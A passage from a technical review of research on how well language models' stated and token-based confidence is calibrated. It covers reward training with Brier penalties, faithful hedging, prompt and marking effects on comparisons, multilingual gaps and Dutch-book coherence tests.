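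Adding a Brier penalty to the reward lowered error on HotpotQA more than instructing the model to think about its uncertainty. The model rewarded only for correct answers had an error of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A separate classifier that judged the right-or-wrong model's answers was nearly as well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. It was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on those other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.58. Using it also requires running two large models.

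### Why confidence stays bunched at high values

A reward can teach a model only about the confidences it actually states. As reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50%, they get few chances to learn when a low one would pay. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* derives the strength of the training signal for each possible value:

push towards a value = its probability × (its expected reward − the average reward)

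Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 50% in the other one. Under the Brier penalty, the push towards 50% is about 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.05, or 25 times stronger. Stating 50% is better in both cases, but the model learns to do so much more slowly when it almost never states 50% to begin with.

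This problem shows up after training too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They therefore added a supervised stage before the reward training. For each question they sampled 50 responses and gave each a target halfway between the share of responses that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, each right response got a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. Over the 50 responses these targets average 0.6, the true success rate, but right responses still have higher targets than wrong ones. They then selected responses so that all target values were equally common, and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning only when it had led to a right answer.

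| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE on eight maths sets | ECE on eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy and Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Supervised stage, then accuracy and Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The supervised stage also lowered both errors for four other methods that reward calibration, but on its own it made the model slightly worse at ranking answers outside maths. All the training used maths problems, and even the best combination had twice as much error on other subjects.

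### Measuring faithful hedging

Calibration requires knowing which answers are right, and *Position* (2026) points out that a model cannot determine this on its own. Faithfulness can be checked without knowing the right answers, by comparing the model's stated confidence with further samples of its answers.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a score. For a claim in a reply, they estimate its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only from the wording. They also ask the question 20 more times and define the model's confidence as the share of new answers that do not contradict the claim. For a reply with one claim:

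faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

In the Australian example, a flat "It's Sydney" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.95, so its faithfulness is 0.95. A hedged reply that leaves a reader 50% sure of Sydney scores 0.55, although it would mislead fewer people.

Counting contradictions also avoids the difficulty of sorting dates such as "1990" and "August 1990" into answer classes, because the score depends only on whether answers contradict each other, and these two do not.

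A model that is nearly always consistent could get a high average just by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges, or one that hedges at random, then scores about 0.5.

They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When asked to express uncertainty, the models did hedge, but their hedges were often misplaced. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and most were below 0.60.

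These low scores might only mean that models use hedges differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever 80% of its samples agreed, a reader could learn to interpret the word as 80% agreement. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models across 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the sample agreement of the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the agreement of new sentences.

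The predictions were fairly accurate within a dataset but less accurate on another one. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned what "perhaps" meant on trivia questions therefore could not rely on that meaning elsewhere. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across datasets, largely because unhedged sentences ranked highest. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

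*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the confidence reasoning models express is moderately faithful to their internal confidence, but the scores depend strongly on how one estimates that internal confidence.

### Teaching a model to hedge by its own samples

Since prompting achieved little, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has four steps:

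1. Sample ten answers to each question from the model.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Convert this share to a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90, and have another language model work it into the sentence.
4. Train the model on all the hedged answers, including the rare ones, so that it learns to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer.

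After training on 5,654 PopQA questions, the open model OLMo2 13B had a faithfulness score of 0.78 on new PopQA questions, up from 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 with a prompt that asked for hedges. It scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report how variable its answers are, at least on short factual questions.

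The hedges can still read strangely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This hedge is faithful if the model rarely gives his name, but few people would answer a question with a name they think is wrong. In the Australian example, the same conversion would teach the model to write that Sydney is certainly the capital and, in the remaining five replies, that Canberra cannot possibly be the capital.

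### Distilling many samples into one number

An answer key can correct such cases. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) also started from agreement among samples, but they measured the model's accuracy at each level of agreement and trained it to state that accuracy. If answers with 95% agreement were right 70% of the time, the model learned to state about 70% for all of them, including Sydney.

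On GSM8K maths problems, this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy barely changed, because the model was trained on its own most common answers. The gains were smaller on medical and legal questions, which the training had not covered.

The improvements also did not reliably carry over to a different way of asking. A model trained to state better confidence scores was not necessarily better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on that comparison did not reliably improve the scores. If one internal estimate produced both judgements, improving either should usually have improved the other. Training on both tasks together worked better.

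Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something similar on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, after preregistering the method and the rules for judging it. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the title, these targets depend on whether the answers are right and not just on whether they agree, so a question that got the same wrong answer ten times would have a target of 5%.

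The registered method kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, which met the registered criteria for stopping the project. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from and kept stating very high confidence almost every time.

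Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so both numbers were about 18 points too extreme. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. The improvement in AUROC needs to be replicated on other models, but the original failure has a clear cause that anyone designing such training can avoid.

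### Whether agreement is a kind of confidence

Wagner and Abend argue that faithfulness involves the same category error, because they do not regard how often a model gives an answer as a measure of its confidence. In an example they take from Yona and colleagues, one model says that Mark Bils was born on March 22, 1958, and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If both models aim for accuracy, each should give its best guess at the date every time, however unsure it is.

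The faithfulness score would then be lower for an honest statement of uncertainty. Suppose the second model's date has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 30% confidence while giving the same date in all 20 samples. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its faithfulness is 1 − |0.3 − 1| = 0.3, because the score compares that confidence with the agreement among the samples, which is 100%.

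The best reply, from Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, is to define stated confidence by the model's behaviour. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer again. Anyone can check this by asking again, and the statement can be true even if the answer is false. They call confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

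They prefer this target because models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Published AUROCs on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. They argue that a model can detect its own uncertainty even if it can't detect its errors.

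This answers the category-error objection, since a statement about repeated answers makes no claim about the world. But it works less well for readers. A user who is told that Sydney is certainly the capital will take this as a statement about Australia. The 2024 score relies on the same reading, because it defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to the claim being true. Agreement among repeated answers can also rise without new evidence, for instance when a developer lowers the sampling temperature or trains the model with rewards.

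Poor discrimination does not favour faithfulness either. Agreement among samples also has an AUROC in this range, and a user can learn no more about the truth from a faithful hedge than from that agreement. Steyvers and colleagues converted agreement to accuracy, which keeps most of the information and expresses it as a chance of being right. That number is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, provided there are marked answers to similar questions.

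Faithful hedges still have an advantage over calibrated ones when nobody has the correct answers, and when developers want to know what a model has learned. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy theories that firmly repeats a falsehood. A calibrated hedge would make the model sound doubtful and hide how firmly it holds the false belief.

Training can also change the answers instead of the stated confidence in them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes training that rewards agreement among a model's right answers to a question and disagreement among its wrong ones. This lowered average ECE across four datasets by up to 57%, with confidence measured from the spread of the answers. If such training worked perfectly, no assistant would say "Sydney" 95 times out of 100, and faithful confidence would also be calibrated.

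## Measuring and comparing the two kinds of confidence

Published comparisons disagree about which kind of confidence is more accurate. Tian and colleagues found that assistants' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the share of their sampled answers that agreed. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence, and by a wider margin on less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement among samples helped identify errors where stated confidence alone did poorly.

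### Why the published comparisons disagree

Ni and colleagues asked four assistants to answer in a few words and add "certain" or "uncertain". They also computed the average log-probability of each answer's tokens and counted the answer as certain if this average passed a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. The score was the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong.

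Some questions came from Google searches. Others asked for a celebrity's mother or father, or asked for the same facts in reverse ("Name a child of ..."). The reversed questions are much harder for models. The last column of the table gives the score for the better of two trivial strategies, calling every answer certain or every answer uncertain.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated label | Token probability | Same label every time |
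|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Google searches | 29.6% | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| ChatGPT, Google searches | 42.3% | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |
| ChatGPT, parents | 57.8% | 62.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| ChatGPT, children | 13.2% | 68.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Token probability scores higher than the stated labels in every row, but its tuned cut-off explains part of the lead. On the questions about children, the cut-off marked 93% of ChatGPT's answers as uncertain, which is usually correct because the model is right only 13% of the time. The stated labels had no tuned cut-off. The wider margin on uncommon questions is therefore weak evidence that token probabilities carry more information there. ChatGPT's results on the other questions are better evidence, because its token probabilities clearly outperform both the stated labels and the trivial strategies.

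Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, on tasks from arithmetic to law. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Using agreement among samples helped detect errors, but no method was consistently best. Methods that used token probabilities did only slightly better than those that didn't, for example with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 685,000 long responses to science and maths questions from open models. Its results also favour agreement between samples: the share of ten samples that gave the same answer was the best-calibrated measure. Stated confidence was not meaningfully related to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models, but tracked it somewhat better in some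 reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Agreement between samples was easy to measure because the question format avoided the usual difficulty of sorting answers by meaning. On the multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about one option at a time and judged it correct or incorrect, so its samples fell into two classes. The other questions had numerical answers.

These studies used different models, questions and prompts, and compared different quantities. Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities for most of their models, so their result does not show that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability. Researchers would have to apply each method to the same answers to find out how much the choice of method matters.

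### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two kinds of confidence in five open assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. Each model answered under Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is right. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong unchanged, and varied only the text before the answer when they computed its length-normalized probability.

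In one version, the answer followed the bare question and the word "Answer:". In another, it followed the original prompt and "Guess:", the same text that preceded the answer when the model wrote it. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Measure | Stated confidence | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
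| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

With the bare question as the prompt, the average absolute difference in ECE between the two kinds of confidence was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt changed the difference by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the difference itself. The better-calibrated measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all eight the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero under both prompts.

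The two average ECEs for token probability are almost identical because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The first is much closer to the accuracy of a model that is right 30% of the time, while the second is closer for a model that is right 80% of the time. Kim and Kang found this pattern in their data, where the original prompt gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

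The AUROC results are harder to attribute to scale, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations under the original prompt, so the prompt changed which answers had higher probabilities. On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than the first set of token probabilities but worse than the second.

Most of this effect came from the instructions, and very little from the request for a probability. Kim and Kang found that a prompt asking only for a guess, as short as possible, changed the average AUROC difference from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token probability.

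Competition between wordings would explain this. An assistant given a bare question may answer in a full sentence, so the probability of the single word "Paris" depends heavily on the assistant's style. An instruction to be brief removes many of the other wordings. With lettered options, the prompt changed ECE by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, which fits this explanation. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE changed by 0.343 on one set of questions.

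The effect was at least as large in four bigger assistants, with up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, the effect on ECE was about half as large, and the original prompt improved AUROC in only 9 of 20 combinations. Kim and Kang did not test commercial models or models that reason before they answer.

### Rating the same answer

A fair comparison also needs both confidences and the mark to be for the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang call this the alignment rule. A researcher would break it by computing the probability of the reference answer, "Canberra", when the model answered "Sydney" and its stated confidence and the mark are both for "Sydney".

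Token probabilities can look better than they are when they are measured on the reference answer instead of the model's own. After the original prompt, the models gave their own answers an average probability of 0.833 when they were right and 0.658 when they were wrong. The reference answers had average probabilities of 0.460 and 0.105 on the same two groups of questions. The gap is larger for the reference answers, so their probabilities separate right from wrong more clearly, but computing them requires the answer key.

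Stated confidence can also depend on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang tested this by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model fill in only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models stated 11 points more confidence in the dataset's main spelling than in the first alternative on its list, though both were correct. The models themselves also tended to use the main spelling.

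Whether an answer was true had little effect on stated confidence. Models' stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the reference answer than for a wrong answer from another model. It was the same for both answers in 46% of cases and higher for the wrong one in 22%. On trivia, when the right answer had the less familiar spelling, stated confidence was 1.9 points higher for the wrong answer.

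The models could recognize an absurd answer, stating 18% confidence on average when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. But in these small models, the wording of a correct answer affected stated confidence more than the difference between a correct answer and a plausible error did. These results weaken a common argument for stated confidence, that it concerns a claim and so does not depend on the words.

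### What a low calibration error can hide

The choice of metric can also decide a comparison. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, as in the earlier example with 0.69. When a real model's confidences fall in a narrow range, its ECE depends mostly on its overall accuracy.

Müller and colleagues report a lower expected calibration error (ECE) for a plot where confidence had no meaningful relation to accuracy than for one where accuracy rose clearly with confidence.

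*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* also points out that a calibration result applies only to the mix of questions it was measured on. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer, and half the questions are about history and half about medicine. If it gets 90% of the history questions and 50% of the medical ones right, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero. For a doctor who asks only about medicine, its stated confidence would be 20 points too high.

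The bins used to compute ECE can hide calibration errors or create them. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.81 and gets 35 right, and gives 50 others a confidence of 0.89 and gets them all right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.11.

Very small bins have the opposite fault, because they can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives two answers a confidence of 0.7, the accuracy in their bin can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the expected gap is 0.29. With 100 answers in the bin, the expected gap falls to about 0.04.

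Binning matters less than the prompt, at least for comparisons of this kind. Kim and Kang tried from 5 to 50 bins, and with every number of bins, which measure was better calibrated depended on the prompt in eight combinations. Three other ways of estimating calibration error changed the difference between the two measures by less than 0.03 on average.

### How the marking changes the result

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy requires marking its answers right or wrong. Tian and colleagues found this difficult when a dataset listed only one acceptable answer, so they had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether the model's answer meant the same thing. Simple text rules are cheaper but make predictable mistakes. Exact matching would reject "George Washington" if the reference answer is "Washington". A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference would accept "Paris, Texas" as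 the capital of France.

Kim and Kang compared two rules for marking answers correct. One required an exact match with the reference, and the other accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. Exact matching lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39%. These averages exclude TruthfulQA because almost no answers there matched exactly. Switching to exact matching changed the ECE difference by 0.181 when token probabilities were measured after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when they were measured after the original prompt.

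Stricter marking can change the difference between the two calibration errors or leave it the same. Suppose a model states 85% confidence, its token probability is 25%, and its accuracy is 50%. The errors are 35 and 25 points, so the token probability's error is smaller by 10 points. If a stricter marker lowers accuracy to 40%, the errors become 45 and 15 points, and the difference grows to 30. If the token probability is instead 73%, both confidences are above the accuracy, so the stricter marker adds 10 points to each error and the difference stays at 12.

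AUROC was less sensitive to the marking. Its difference moved by about 0.03 under either prompt.

### Confidence in the claims of a long reply

Long replies need more than one confidence score because they usually contain both right and wrong claims. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a reader can't tell from a single score of 0.7 which sentences in a reply to trust. Their method uses a language model to split the reply into claims of at most 15 words. It then assigns each claim a confidence based on the model's own assessment, how many other sampled replies contain the claim, or a mixture of the two.

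For GPT-4o on trivia questions, this method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.090 for the length-normalized probability of the answer. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.208 against 0.163, and so was its AUROC, at 0.623 against 0.765. Its confidence matched the average accuracy almost perfectly, though it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE rose to 0.412 on TruthfulQA, where the model often repeats a misconception in every sample. Both datasets consist of short questions, so the results are weak evidence about replies of several paragraphs.

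Token probabilities are hard to assign to an extracted claim because it is a paraphrase of the reply. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, GPT-3.5 sometimes rewords the passage that a claim came from, so the researchers match the reworded passage to the sentence in the reply that shares the longest string with it. Two claims from one sentence can therefore get the same confidence, even if the model was sure of a person's birthplace and guessed the year. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models' better calibration on short answers did not always extend to paragraphs.

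Comparing several sampled replies adds two difficulties. The samples may reword the same facts or give them in a different order. The same claim can also come from different tokens in each sample, with different probabilities. *DECK* (2026), which classifies errors by a model's consistency and confidence, lists both problems as open.

Multiplying probabilities over a whole reply does not work either. Müller and colleagues tested a measure that finds, at each token, the total probability the model gave to alternatives that would keep the meaning, then multiplies these totals together. Like a sequence probability, the product shrinks towards zero as a reply gets longer, and in their tests it had no useful relation to accuracy.

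Stated confidence doesn't require matching claims to tokens. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims, each with a confidence score. *LoVeC* (2025) instead has the model add a confidence score to each sentence, so the text doesn't have to be split into claims. In one of its tests, models only score text that was fixed in advance, so a model can't appear better calibrated because it wrote vaguer or easier sentences.

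Claims in a reply also depend on one another, and measuring calibration one claim at a time doesn't detect this. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of ten claims each and is 90% confident in every claim. In ten of the biographies, it confuses the subject with someone of the same name and gets every claim wrong, while the other 90 contain no errors. The model is right on 900 of the 1,000 claims, so its ECE is zero. A reader has a 90% chance of getting a biography with no errors.

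If errors instead occurred independently across claims, the confidence in each claim would be the same and the ECE would still be close to zero, but only 35% of biographies would be free of errors (0.9 to the tenth power). Dependence also makes the measured accuracy less certain. With 1,000 claims, the standard error is about one percentage point if errors are independent and about three if they come in blocks of ten. Abbasli and colleagues leave dependent claims to future work.

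### Other languages and translation

Most of these comparisons used English, and the results do not carry over to every language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. In English, the probability of the option letter separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. In the African languages, the AUROC was 0.60, and accuracy was about half that in English.

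The models may have been worse at judging their answers in African languages, or the questions may have been harder for them. To try to separate these explanations, Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same in both groups. The AUROC gap then shrank almost to zero, because confidence also ranked answers poorly on hard English questions.

Grimbly then grouped the questions by how often other models got the English version wrong, and compared languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the details of the comparison. This comparison is more informative because it keeps the easy questions, but it is still inconclusive. Accuracy was lower in the African languages in almost every group, so matching questions by their difficulty in English did not make them equally difficult across languages.

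Stated confidence and letter probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for letter probabilities. Some replies had no readable confidence, and counting them as wrong reversed which of the two prompts appeared more accurate, so a comparison that drops such replies without saying so can mislead.

Recalibration lowered the ECE of the letter probabilities in African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not make the confidences much more useful. Grimbly also measured the share of questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its error rate in English. The share was 7.6%, and recalibration barely changed it because the answers stayed in the same order. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised the share to 50.8%.

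Translation is a harder test for token probabilities because the probability is split among many good translations of the same sentence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) studied translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B. Human annotators had marked the errors. The study compared token probabilities with the confidence the models stated when asked about one word at a time.

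The table includes the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The F1 score measures how well a method finds errors. It is high only if the method flags most of the errors and few correct tokens.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama 3 | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stated number for each word | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
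| Stated phrase for each word | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Entropy had the lowest calibration error for both models, but stated phrases were best at finding Llama 3's errors. A low calibration error was easy to achieve on this data. Labelling tokens at random gave F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.06, which implies that only about one token in 20 was wrong. A method that gave every token 95% confidence would therefore have had a calibration error near zero without finding any errors.

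Stated and token-based confidence were almost uncorrelated in these translations, with the highest average rank correlation at 0.17. Ni and colleagues had found correlations between 0.13 and 0.38 for individual answers to factual questions. Because the two measures are so weakly correlated, combining them might work better than using either alone, but a good result for one is little evidence of a good result for the other.

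### What a sound comparison has to report

Many published comparisons leave out details that could change their result. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 comparisons, which together used 15 methods of obtaining a probability. For four of these methods, the papers did not give the full text that came before the answer. Of the other 11, six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five used one that did. The papers were not a random sample, so the review shows that practices differ but not how common each one is.

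Taken together, the experiments suggest that a comparison should report at least the following:

- the full prompt and settings that produced each answer, and the exact text before the answer when the researchers computed its probability
- how they combined the token probabilities, since using only the first token moved the ECE difference by 0.05 to 0.06 in Kim and Kang's tests
- the source and exact wording of any answer they gave the model to rate
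- the rule for marking answers, and the number of replies they dropped
- a measure of ranking such as AUROC beside the calibration error, preferably with a reliability diagram
- the difference between the two kinds of confidence with an interval, calculated by resampling the same questions for both

Researchers who compare languages should also report the gap after adjusting for difficulty, as Grimbly recommends, and explain how they measured difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would go further and report a calibration score with every benchmark result. This is feasible for questions with definite answers, because the answers are already graded. For open-ended text, researchers still don't agree on how to define a reply's confidence or its correctness.

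No prompt gives the "true" token probability of an answer, so the best prompt depends on how people will use the number. If a system uses confidence to decide whether to show its own answer, its developers should measure the probability and choose the cut-off under the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang fitted a correction under one prompt and applied it to probabilities from the other. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted under the same prompt as the probabilities, by 0.12 to 0.15 on average with one standard method.

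## Whether the numbers behave like degrees of belief

A degree of belief, or credence, is an agent's confidence that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A model's numbers can be well calibrated without being credences. A constant forecast can have zero calibration error, and Lin and colleagues pointed out that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

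Calibration is also an average over many questions, and it doesn't measure whether confidences in related claims are consistent with each other. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow should be 30% confident that it won't, and at most 70% confident that it will both rain and be windy. Confidences that obey the rules of probability in this way are called coherent.

Many philosophers think that an agent needs at least rough coherence to have beliefs at all, and researchers can test for coherence without knowing any right answers. Coherence doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs, though. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% can be perfectly coherent.

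### Bets that a model is sure to lose

The classic argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.4, 40 cents should be a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the model's prices that guarantees the bettor a profit. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such a set exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

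Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this theorem into a test. They gave models a share's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range, measured in standard deviations. One set of answers included these three:

| Next day's return | Model's probability | Bettor's move |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket |
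| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket |

The two smaller ranges make up the large one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor collects on one of the smaller ranges exactly when they must pay out on the large one, so the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

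The largest guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In this example, raising the first two by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the conflict.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a particular share on a particular date. They asked 14 questions about each stock-day, covering every combination of four ranges, and put each question in a separate conversation. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25.

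Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so models probably have little room to differ in accuracy. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, and most of the seven notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit. One was about having coffee that morning, and another was about the person's phone battery being at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and one with a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Optimism could justify a higher probability of a gain, but the probability of a loss should then fall by the same amount.

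Neither rounding nor randomness explains much of this model's incoherence. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, and 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Incoherence also grew when the questions linked two shares or several days.

### One conversation or several

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with questions about future political, economic and social events. It tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When the models answered the questions in separate conversations, most sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and rule tested. When they answered in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

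Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation to draw on across conversations. The single-conversation results are weaker evidence of coherent credences than they look, because a model that has just written 70% for an event can subtract to get 30% for its opposite, whatever it would have written if asked about the opposite first.

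GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the same question nearly always agreed across separate conversations. The conflicts arose between answers to different questions, and any one of those conversations would probably have produced the conflicting number if it had started with the other question. The model therefore doesn't fit well with the view that each conversation is a separate believer, and that conversations can conflict as two people can disagree, without either being incoherent.

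### When sampled answers break the rules

Researchers can run the same kind of test on the spread of a model's sampled answers, but this requires an extra assumption. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou define a model's credence in an answer as the total probability it gives to the possible worlds in which that answer is correct. Sampling instead measures how often the model gives the answer. To treat the second number as the first, one has to assume that, for every question:

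frequency of an answer among the samples = credence that the answer is correct

Research on agreement among samples usually assumes, without saying so, that the frequency of an answer among a model's samples equals the model's credence in that answer. This assumption is called sampling faithfulness. However, samples vary because the software draws tokens at random, while a credence below 1 reflects ignorance about the world. Someone who always guesses "heads" for a coin with a 70% chance of heads violates the assumption, because the frequency of the guess is 1 and their credence in heads is 0.7.

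Matta and colleagues' main test uses questions with two steps, such as where the director of a film was born. A second version gives the director's name and asks only for the birthplace. The second version should be easier, so they expect confidence in it to be at least as high. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, agreement among 16 samples was lower on the second version in 31% of cases.

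Some of these cases may be coherent. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to Smith being the director and close to 100% to Smith having been born in Leeds. It should then assign about 95% to the director having been born in Leeds. If the easier question names Jones as the director, and the model has no information about Jones, its confidence in any birthplace should drop sharply, because the question contains new information that contradicts its belief about the director.

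The measurements are also noisy. A share based on 16 samples has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar confidences. Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't responsible for the violations, because taking more samples increased the effect of rewording a question. But that check didn't cover two-step questions. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which alters the model's distribution.

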